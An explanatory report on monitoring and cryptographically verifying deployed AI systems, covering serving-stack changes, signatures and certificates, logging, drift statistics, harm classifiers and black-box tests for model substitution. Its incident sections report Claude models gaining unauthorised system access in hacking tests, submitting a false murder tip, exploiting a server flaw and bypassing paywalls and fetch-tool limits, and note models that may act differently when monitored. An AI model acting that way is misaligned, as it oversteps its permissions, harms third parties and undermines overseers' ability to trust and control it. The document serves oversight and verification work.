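# Monitoring and Cryptographically Verifying AI Systems in Operation

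## What there is to check once an AI system is in use

Developers usually test an AI model before they release it, under conditions they control. Monitoring and verification cover the period after release, when an operator, the organisation that runs the model and serves it to others, answers requests from people who cannot see its machines. The operator can change the model or the software around it, on purpose or by accident, and the people who depend on the answers may want to know whether it has. Some of the evidence they can get comes from ordinary record-keeping and testing, and the rest relies on cryptography, which web browsers also use to check that they have reached a bank's real website.

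Suppose an insurance company tests a language model in January by having it sort two thousand old claims. It likes the results and signs a contract with the operator. By July, its staff think the sorting has got worse. The insurer still sends its requests to the same endpoint (the network address at which the operator serves the model), under the same model name, and still gets text back, but it can't tell from the text whether the January model wrote it. The operator may have swapped the model, the claims may have changed, or the staff may have grown harder to please.

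The contract may even include a promise about this. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights and configuration behind each model ID, and to release any update under a new ID. (Weights are the numbers learned in training that, with the code that runs them, determine what a model computes.) The promise does not cover the serving infrastructure, so the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can all change. Anthropic tells customers who notice odd behaviour from a stable ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. An operator could therefore keep such a promise and still give the insurer a system that behaves differently from the one it tested.

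### The layers of a deployed system

What the insurer calls "the model" is a stack of parts, and different people can change different parts of it.

The lowest layer of the system is the model's weights. The developer can release new ones, an operator that hosts someone else's model can load a different file, and anyone who fine-tunes the model (trains it further on their own data) ends up with new weights. A model's name does not always identify one set of weights. Google Cloud offers aliases for its Gemini models that move to the newest stable version automatically. An insurer whose software uses such an alias may well be running a different model in July than in January, without anyone having broken a promise. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for one of its models, describes snapshots as a way for customers to lock in a version.

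The next thing to check is the inference software, which runs a trained model on an input to produce an output. For a large model, this involves splitting the work across many chips, computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is a rare detailed account of how this layer fails. In August 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in load balancing then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The routing was also "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. A separate misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third fault came from a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into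 instructions for the chip, and could exclude the most likely next token from consideration. This shows that the operator's suppliers can also change this layer unintentionally. The effects can also depend on where a customer buys access. On Google's cloud, the routing error touched fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so it could have affected two customers of the same model very differently.

A system in use also has default settings and a system prompt, which is the standing instruction that the operator or an application builder puts before the user's words. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a series of problems with the company's programming tool, Claude Code, in spring 2026. In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut delays; users disliked the result, and the company reversed the change a month later. In April,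 it added a line to the system prompt asking for short replies. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line after four days.

The same episode shows that a change to a model's memory can change its behavior. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can use it at the next step. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. A bug cleared it again at every turn for the rest of the session, and the model seemed forgetful and repetitive. Neither the weights nor the interface that outside developers use to send requests to the models had changed.

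Safeguards are a separate layer to check because they can determine which model answers a request. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that checked requests to GPT-5.3-Codex for signs of suspicious hacking activity and routed high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. OpenAI has handled later cases more openly. Its *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error message for customers whose traffic crosses a threshold, though the model behind an alias can still change and depends on what access OpenAI has approved. Where Codex users can retry a delayed request on a faster, weaker model, OpenAI promises not to use that control to switch their model without telling them.

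The last part of the stack is the tools, such as search engines, databases and programs that run code. The insurer may own some of these, but others belong to outside parties. An agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools, websites or other software) can therefore start behaving differently because someone redesigned a web page.

In both episodes, Anthropic's engineers at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and the company's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Anthropic took weeks to identify the problems even though it could inspect its own servers and source code, while the insurer has only the replies to examine.

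### Four questions

"Is it the same system?" turns out to be several questions, and evidence that answers one can leave the others open.

- **Who runs it?** The endpoint might belong to the operator named in the contract, to a reseller, or to an impostor.
- **Which model is it?** This asks about the weights: whether the file that produced the July replies is the file that produced the January ones.
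- **How does the operator run it?** Here belong the inference software, the settings, the system prompt, the safeguards and whatever the system remembers.
- **What is it doing?** This one is about the replies and actions themselves, and whether they are correct, lawful or safe.

The insurer can be certain who its operator is without knowing which model it gets. In the Claude Code episode, customers knew the operator and had the right model, but the work still got worse.

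Research on model substitution tends not to distinguish which model a provider runs from how the provider runs it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), for example, writes P_spec(y|x) for the probability that the advertised model gives reply y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) for the probability that the provider's real system gives it. The provider is honest if the two match, and has substituted the model if they differ for some of the prompts that customers send. This definition can be tested statistically, but taken literally, it also counts an operator as substituting if it kept the right weights and edited its system prompt, or if its router temporarily malfunctioned.

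*API-TAIL* (2026), a method for auditing language models from their text alone, starts from the problem that honest providers choose their own temperature (a setting for how random each word choice is), repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. An auditor therefore has to compare a provider's output against a family of acceptable distributions rather than a single correct one. A dishonest provider can avoid detection by keeping its output within that family. It can also send just a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, so that no single reply reveals the substitution.

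### Monitoring produces evidence, verification gives reason to believe it

Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system after it has gone into use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) includes tracking, evaluation and data collection of any kind. Verification gives someone a reason to believe what the measurements show. When the operator sends the insurer a chart showing 97% accuracy for July, it is sharing the results of monitoring. The insurer might still wonder whose claims the operator measured, which model it used, and whether it left out a bad week.

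How much this matters depends on who might be lying. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) separates monitoring and verification from enforcement, which means making a system keep to a limit. It sorts possible adversaries by role: developer, deployer, end user, and whoever fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. The deployer, or operator, can lie about which model it has deployed. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms Ansari surveys already rest on technology in commercial use, but that rating assumes a cooperative deployer and a user of modest ability. Ansari rates none of the twenty adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

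Good monitoring may be all the insurer needs if the operator is honest, but a dishonest operator's own monitoring is of very little use, and the insurer is badly placed to do better. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that users and outside auditors typically see only a fixed interface and have to check after the fact, with no control over sampling or internal logs. They can infer what they can from the text, or ask the operator for something extra that it would find hard to fake.

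Cryptography can provide the extra assurance. The strongest form is what *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) calls computational integrity, the assurance that a particular output came from running a particular program on a particular input. The most basic form is a digital signature, which most of the stronger forms also use.

### From a key to a checked signature

Say the operator wants to send the insurer this statement: "On 1 July this endpoint serves model M, and the hash of its weights file is H."

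A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, from the US standards agency NIST, requires a hash function for which no feasible amount of computing can find an input that gives a hash chosen in advance, or two different inputs with the same hash. Changing one weight out of billions changes H, so the insurer can compare two enormous files by comparing two short strings, provided somebody gives it the right string to compare with.

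To sign, the operator needs a pair of keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it hands out. RSA, one of the methods NIST approves, can be worked through by hand with small numbers.

1. The operator picks two prime numbers, 61 and 53, and multiplies them to get 3233. It picks a second number, 17. Its public key is the pair (3233, 17).
2. From the primes it works out a private number, 413. The link is that 17 × 413 = 7021, which leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 780, the least common multiple of 60 and 52. As a result, raising a number to the power 413 and then to the power 17, keeping only the remainder after division by 3233 each time, gives back the number it started with.
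3. The operator hashes its statement. Real hashes are far longer, but say this one is 2790. It raises 2790 to the power 413, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, 65. That is the signature, and it goes to the insurer along with the statement.
4. The insurer hashes the statement for itself and gets 2790. It then raises 65 to the power 17, divides by 3233, and finds a remainder of 2790. The numbers agree, so the signature checks out.

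If someone had changed "July" to "June" on the way, the insurer's own hash would have been different and the comparison would have failed. A forger who knows only the public key has to split 3233 into its primes to find 413. Anyone can do that with 3233, so NIST requires a product at least 2,048 bits long, which is more than 600 decimal digits. Real RSA signatures also pad the hash in a prescribed way to block some shortcuts. NIST does not expect the methods in this standard to withstand a large quantum computer. NIST's *Digital Signatures* records that in August 2024 the US government approved two signature standards designed to withstand one.

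### Whose key is it?

So far the insurer knows that whoever holds the private key matching the public key (3233, 17) signed the statement, but not whether that is the operator. Anyone can make a key pair, sign a message and claim to be, in NIST's example, the President of the United States.

A certificate closes this gap. A certificate authority, or CA, checks who the operator is and then signs a short document that binds the operator's name to its public key. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) defines the internet's standard format for certificates. To check the authority's signature, the insurer needs the authority's public key, which may itself arrive in a certificate from a higher authority, and so on. The chain ends at a root authority, whose key the insurer's software already holds, often because it came with the browser or the operating system. The authorities, the certificates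 and the rules about them make up a public-key infrastructure, or PKI. With a PKI, the insurer still has to trust a few root authorities, but not every stranger it deals with.

Certificates also expire on a date written into them. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on their rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of certificates for public websites from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. According to Hicks, in *47-Day TLS Certificates*, the limit has been 200 days since March 2026 and drops to 100 in March 2027.

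Sometimes the authority has to revoke a certificate before it expires, for example because the operator has changed its name or a thief has copied its private key. In the method Cooper describes, the authority regularly publishes a signed and dated list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, and the insurer's software fetches a recent copy and looks for the serial number of the operator's certificate. (Software can also check a single certificate online.) New lists may come out hourly, daily or weekly. A thief can therefore keep signing as the operator until someone notices the theft, the authority learns of it and publishes its next list, and the insurer downloads that list. Short certificate lifetimes help because the stolen key's certificate soon expires even if nobody reports the theft.

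### What a valid signature proves

If the certificate chain reaches a trusted root, the certificates are within their validity dates, no serial number is on a revocation list, and the signature verifies, the insurer knows that someone with the operator's private key signed this exact statement and that nobody has altered it since. Whether that person was acting for the operator depends on how well the certificate authority checked the operator's identity and how well the operator protected its key.

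The insurer still doesn't know whether the statement is true. The operator could sign it on 1 July while serving a model half the size, and every check above would pass. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about data from the web. A system can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but this doesn't prove that it is raining in New York.

A signature alone also does not prove when the operator made it. An undated statement signed in January still verifies in July, so a careful verifier asks for a date from a source it trusts, or sends a fresh random number for the operator to sign with the statement. According to NIST, a failed check shows only that the signature does not verify with that key, not whether the data are correct.

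Signatures are still useful against an operator that lies. A third party, such as a court, can check the same signature years later, and the operator will struggle to deny having made the statement. The insurer would need other evidence to show that the statement was a lie.

That other way of checking has to involve someone besides the operator, or something the operator cannot easily fake. The kinds of evidence differ mostly in whom or what they rely on. One kind is remote attestation, in which a processor signs a report of which software started on it. Another is a proof that lets a verifier check a computation without repeating it.

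| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | Whom or what the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's records | The operator | The operator |
| Tests from outside | The verifier, or an auditor it hires | The tester, and that the operator treats test requests like any others |
| Certificates | A certificate authority | The authority's checks, and the holder's care with its key |
| Signed model files and logs | The developer for files, the operator or a log keeper for logs | The signer, and for logs whoever watches for tampering |
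| Hardware attestation | A processor in the operator's data centre | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine |
| Repeated computation | A second party that runs the same model on the same input | That second party, and its copy of the weights |
| Mathematical proof | The operator | The proof method and its software, and whoever vouches that the weights in the proof belong to the named model |

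## What operators record about their own systems

The operator already holds a good deal of evidence about its own system, because every request passes through its machines, which can store a copy. No outsider has all the requests. When the insurer complains in July that the sorting has got worse, the operator's logs are the natural first place to look for the cause.

### What goes into a log

A useful entry for one of the insurer's claims holds the text of the request and the reply, the time, and the account that sent the request. It also holds the conditions the model ran under, such as the exact snapshot, the system prompt version, the temperature and the server. If the model called a tool, such as a database of policies, the entry also needs the call, the result and any error messages.

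Operators can easily omit from their logs which server handled each request, and the 2025 routing fault in Claude Sonnet 4 shows why that record matters. The fault sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers at the start and 16% in the worst hour. Suppose the model got 3% of requests wrong on the right servers and 6% wrong on the wrong ones. The overall error rate would rise from 3% to 3.024% at the start, which nobody would notice, and to only 3.48% in the worst hour. An operator that had logged the server could calculate the error rate for each group of servers and see the difference between 3% and 6%.

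Operators also need a log of their own changes. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most likely next token, and added a workaround. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a compiler bug that the workaround had been masking. Complaints then jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but the engineers did not immediately connect the complaints to that change.

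These records are hard to collect. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they struggle to log systems whose parts run on many separate machines. Employees also use AI services through personal accounts, which their employers' logs don't cover.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy. To detect it, an operator compares recent data with data from a baseline period, usually one when the operator was satisfied with the system.

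Suppose the model passed 10% of 2,000 claims to a human in January and 13% of 2,000 claims in July. Even if nothing had changed, the two shares would differ a little by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of such a difference, is √(0.115 × 0.885 × (1/2000 + 1/2000)), or about 1 percentage point, where 0.115 is the share for both months together. The 3-point gap is three times that, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 1,000. An operator that ran the same test on 100 measures every day, with fresh data, would still get a false alarm about every three days on average.

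The operator can compare inputs in a similar way. If the claims were 50% car, 30% home and 20% travel in January, and 40%, 30% and 30% in July, adding up the differences and halving the total gives 10%. That is the share of claims that would have to change type to turn one mix into the other. Free text has no ready-made types, so an operator can train a small classifier to tell January's requests from July's. The classifier is scored by its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If the AUC stays near 0.5 on requests the classifier was not trained on, the classifier has found no difference between the months.

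None of this shows whether the model is performing worse. A hailstorm changes the mix of claims, but the model may still handle them well. If the insurer changes its definition of flood damage, the claims and replies can look the same as they did in January even though more of the replies are wrong.

Measuring accuracy takes correct answers to compare with. Suppose staff check 200 replies a day and normally find about 6 errors. The model then gets slightly worse, and over the next six days they find 9, 11, 8, 12, 10 and 11. A common rule raises an alarm at three standard deviations above normal, which here means 14 errors in a day, so it would miss all six days. A cumulative-sum chart, a tool from factory quality control, adds up the small excesses. Each day the operator updates a running total:

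S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + errors today − 6 − 2)

The 6 is the normal number of errors, and the 2 is an allowance for ordinary variation, commonly half the increase the operator wants to detect. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of low error counts can't hide a later rise. With the errors above, the total runs 1, 4, 4, 8, 10, 13. An alarm set at 12 goes off on the sixth day. A lower setting would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

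Rao and colleagues found in the research literature that in many uses the correct answers come late, are expensive to get or never arrive. The insurer may learn that the model misjudged a claim only when the customer appeals months later. Customers whose claims the model wrongly approved have no reason to appeal, so the known errors are mostly ones that went against the customer. The operator can at least record each error under the date of the original reply, so that an old fault does not look like a new one, and keep in mind that recent months will look too good until the appeals come in.

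An operator can also pay people to check a random sample. If they find errors in 3% of 400 replies, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.3% to 4.7%, so a sample of that size would not reveal a rise from 3% to 4%. The operator can also keep asking the model a fixed set of questions with known answers. This removes the wait, but the questions have to be sensitive to the fault. Anthropic's questions were not sensitive enough in 2025, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

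### Scanning live traffic for rare harm

Operators run classifiers over live traffic to catch what averages don't reveal, such as a single conversation in which someone gets help with a weapon. These models score how likely a conversation is to be harmful, and any score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

The difficulty is that harmful conversations are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, one in a million is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. There are 10 harmful conversations, and the monitor catches nearly all of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,990 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. The chance that a flagged conversation is really harmful is therefore

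(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. If a reviewer needs two minutes per alarm, the operator needs some forty people working full time to find ten conversations. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in a million.

A second, more careful classifier can recheck the alarms from the first. If it also catches 99% of the real cases and wrongly passes 1% of the false alarms, about 10 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but both might well wrongly flag a murder scene in a novel.

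Anthropic has used a two-stage search on a very large scale, though on its own tests and training runs rather than customers' traffic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 transcripts found those three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

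Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The earlier search had failed because nobody ran it on the right transcripts, so a better classifier would not have helped.

An operator also can't easily check a figure like 99%. In the example above, the monitor misses one harmful conversation every ten days, so someone reading unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 100 million to find one. The operator instead has to plant harmful examples and count how many the monitor catches, but real attackers may behave differently. These tests can also cover less than they first appear to. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a document on the risks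 of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to make clear that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system and not the whole system. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman list how and when to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems among the field's open questions.

Small percentages also need converting into numbers of events. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's published test results for Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring after the fact found the model getting round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. Over 10 million outputs, those limits would allow up to 1,000 cases of the first and 20 of the second, counting only what the monitor caught.

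Some classifiers act before any harm happens. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from Anthropic, describes one that checks whether a model is trying to break out of a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI similarly reroutes customers' suspected hacking requests, as described earlier. Every false alarm from such a monitor interrupts someone's work, so 10,000 a day would be a problem even if the operator could afford enough reviewers.

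### Who may read the logs, and for how long

The logs that help most with diagnosis are also the most intrusive. The insurer's claims contain people's addresses, injuries and bank details, and an engineer looking into a complaint would have to read some of them. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2025, this kept them from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults.

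Removing names does not fully protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research on the risk that a third party could work out who a user was from timestamps and details of an agent's activities, which an incident report might contain. Summaries of many conversations are safer, but they lose the detail that an investigator wants. Privacy law and promises to business customers can also stop an operator from sharing its logs. Ansari argues that monitoring every query affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that the law on this is less developed than the technology.

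Deleting logs early protects users' privacy but also destroys evidence. Anthropic found the January incident at least six months after it happened. If it had kept its transcripts for only 90 days, it would have deleted the relevant ones by then. Those transcripts recorded the company's own tests, so keeping them does little harm to anyone's privacy. Keeping customers' conversations is harder to justify because they contain more private information.

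As a compromise, the operator could delete the text after a few weeks and keep the rest of the entry for longer: the time, snapshot, server, classifier score and a hash of the text. The insurer, which has its own copy of the text, could still show that its copy matches the operator's entry, but the operator could no longer run a better classifier over the old conversations. If a text is short and predictable, someone could guess it, hash the guess and compare the hashes, so the operator would need to mix a secret random value into each hash.

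### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026, NIST published AI 800-4, a study by Rao and colleagues of the difficulties people face when monitoring AI systems in use. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for invited outside specialists and a larger one for members of its AI Consortium. About 200 outside experts took part. The centre's staff also reviewed 87 papers and sorted what they had heard and read into six categories of monitoring.

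| Category | What the operator wants to know | A difficulty that came up |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Too few reliable correct answers to compare with |
| Operation | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they want |
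| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules that apply to it? | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single case shows it |

Other complaints applied to every category. Participants had no agreed standards for monitoring and no settled place to report an incident. Some did not know what they were supposed to do after detecting an anomaly. Participants also said that monitoring is expensive, that customers may not want to pay for it, and that a company gains little from publicising its own incidents.

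The study shows that practitioners have these problems, but not how common or serious each one is. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The speakers are anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether a complaint came from a leading laboratory or a small agency. A topic's share of the comments depends on who attended and what the moderators asked. For example, human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting the subject, but the workshops may also have attracted people who care about it. The literature search ended in June 2025, before all the incidents described next except the one involving Grok. The study did not test whether any monitoring method works.

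### How long real faults went unnoticed

Anthropic introduced the Sonnet 4 routing fault on 5 August 2025. Users began complaining within days, but the company opened an investigation only in late August and deployed a fix on 4 September. By then, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had sent at least one message that was routed to the wrong kind of server. The bug behind the stray Thai and Chinese characters lasted eight days. According to Anthropic, the faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to any one cause.

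On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answer to questions about baseball and pictures of dogs. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users spotted the problem, which lasted several hours. Two days later, xAI blamed an unauthorised change made to the system prompt early on 14 May. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the change had bypassed the company's review process, and that xAI promised tighter checks and a round-the-clock team to catch answers that its automated systems miss.

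It was the second such episode in three months. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recounts that in February xAI admitted someone had changed the prompt to keep Musk and Donald Trump from being named as leading sources of misinformation, and blamed a former OpenAI employee. A log of changes inside xAI could presumably show who edited the prompt and who approved it, but outsiders have only the company's statements.

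The longest of these delays involved an event that no user could have noticed. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form with a claim to remember someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

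Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had ended up in the site's spam, so no investigator had seen it and nobody had complained.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described similar cases, in which Claude models exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built new tools to detect and block such actions. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts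 internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the tools blocked all of the reported cases, though this is a limited test because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

In these incidents, how quickly the fault was found depended more on how noticeable it was than on how much the operator had logged. Grok's answers were public and bizarre. The Sonnet 4 replies looked like ordinary bad answers, and the police tip went unread until Anthropic looked for it.

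### What an outsider can learn from the operator's records

If an operator may be dishonest, records that make it look good are weak evidence. A NIST workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" Admissions are easier to believe, since a company has little reason to make up a report that its model submitted a false murder tip. But admissions show only the minimum number of incidents. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) mentions that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September 2026. A reader can't tell from that number whether OpenAI's models misbehave less than Anthropic's or whether OpenAI searched less thoroughly.

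An outsider has more reason to trust an operator's record when someone else holds a second record of the same event. Fortune reports that the Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and that they then found it in the site's own records. Anthropic could not have created that entry afterwards. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose something similar on a larger scale in *Position*, where governments would combine information about how people use AI models with information about incidents and their effects. Some laws already require operators to monitor their systems, but a legal duty to keep a log does not make the log accurate.

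Publishing part of a system only partly helps outsiders verify it. After the May incident, xAI began posting Grok's system prompts online. But tests in April had found that Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder infers that xAI may have other ways of steering the answers, such as further training. Readers also have to take xAI's word that the published prompt is the one in use.

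The insurer can keep its own log of every request it sends and every reply it gets. If the operator later produces different text for 3 July, the insurer will know that one of the two logs is wrong, and a third party could tell which one from signed replies or a tamper-evident log. Matching logs would show what the two companies sent each other, but not which weights produced the replies, because that field appears only in the operator's log and the operator filled it in.

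## Testing a served model from outside

The insurer sees only the model's replies, but it can choose its requests and repeat them as often as it likes. Without the operator's help, it could save the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts in January, send the same prompts again in July, and compare the two sets of answers.

The comparison is difficult because the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt. At ordinary settings, the operator's software picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token, but small numerical differences between runs still sometimes change which token that is. The insurer therefore has to collect many replies from each month and check whether both sets could have come from the same source.

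### One distribution or two?

Let P stand for the probabilities of all possible replies in January, and Q for those in July. The insurer can't see P or Q, only samples from them. It measures how far apart the two samples are, then calculates how often samples would be at least that far apart if P = Q. This frequency is the p-value. If it is very small, the insurer concludes that the probabilities have changed.

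If the insurer has a trusted copy of the model, it can instead sample P from the copy and Q from the endpoint. This could catch an operator that had served the wrong model all along, which a comparison of January with July would miss.

Early studies compared test scores. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested different versions of ChatGPT on several sets of questions to see how its behaviour had changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that these versions were already known to be different, and that the approach takes thousands of queries. A project called DailyBench tried to test five models this way four times a day, but it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

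Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin framed the problem as the P = Q question above and called their method Model Equality Testing. It compares the text of the replies, so it doesn't need questions with known answers. For each pair of replies, it counts the positions at which the characters differ. It then checks whether replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do.

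This makes the method sensitive to trivial differences in formatting. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried it on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and it reported a difference in every trial. The service had been dropping the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the method reported a difference in only 21% of trials.

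### Tracking log probabilities

Some operators send, along with each token, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely candidates. An insurer that sees only the word "The" in a reply learns that "The" came up once. If the reply also includes a log probability of −1.00 for that word, the insurer learns that the model gave it a 37% chance, which would otherwise take hundreds of replies to estimate.

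These numbers also wobble from one request to the next, so an exact match is too much to ask for. Chauvin and colleagues treat them as samples and compare their averages:

1. The tester sends the one-letter prompt "x" and asks for a single token of output. The operator returns the 5 to 20 most likely tokens with their log probabilities.
2. The tester repeats this several times at each date.
3. For each token, the tester averages the log probabilities from each date. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the tester gives it the lowest value on that list, since its real value can't be higher.
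4. The tester takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and averages these differences over all the tokens. The result is S.

To find out whether S is large, the tester shuffles the data. For a single token and three requests at each date, suppose the January values are −0.98, −1.00 and −1.02, and the July values are −1.18, −1.21 and −1.24. The averages are −1.00 and −1.21, so S is 0.21. If nothing had changed, the date labels would be arbitrary, so every way of dividing the six values into two groups of three would be equally likely. There are 20 ways to do this, and only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped give an S of 0.21 or more. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, which is weak evidence of a change. With ten requests at each date there are 184,756 ways, so the p-value could be as low as about 1 in 92,000. In practice, a computer tries a random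 sample of the regroupings.

The letter "x" works as a test prompt even though it has nothing to do with insurance claims, because fine-tuning usually changes nearly all of a model's weights and so leaves traces in the reply to almost any prompt. Prompts of up to 33 tokens did only slightly better than "x".

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and compared log-probability tracking with two other methods.

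| Method | What it compares | AUC | Smallest share of deleted weights it reliably caught | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

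The lead over the algebra questions in AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, is within the margin of error, but the differences in cost and in sensitivity to deleted weights are much larger. All three methods were weak at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts far fewer numbers. In one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did. The models had at most 8 billion weights, so the results may not carry over exactly to the much larger models that companies sell.

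The researchers then sent an hourly request to each of 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 replies with the next day's, and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. Over a combined 42.8 years of monitoring, they found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months.

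Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, though users might expect them to be the most stable because anyone can keep a copy of the original file. Many of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models, so these models would have had a large share of the changes anyway. The rates still differ a lot by provider. The 33 endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI had one suspected change in 9.7 endpoint-years, while the rest had 36 in 33.1.

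Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real changes to a model. In one case, the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, which probably means the provider had altered how its software turns tokens into text. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer, and the other two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

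### Prompts that sit on a border

Log-probability tracking fails if the operator doesn't return log probabilities, and most don't. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, and only 164 of them (23%) returned any.

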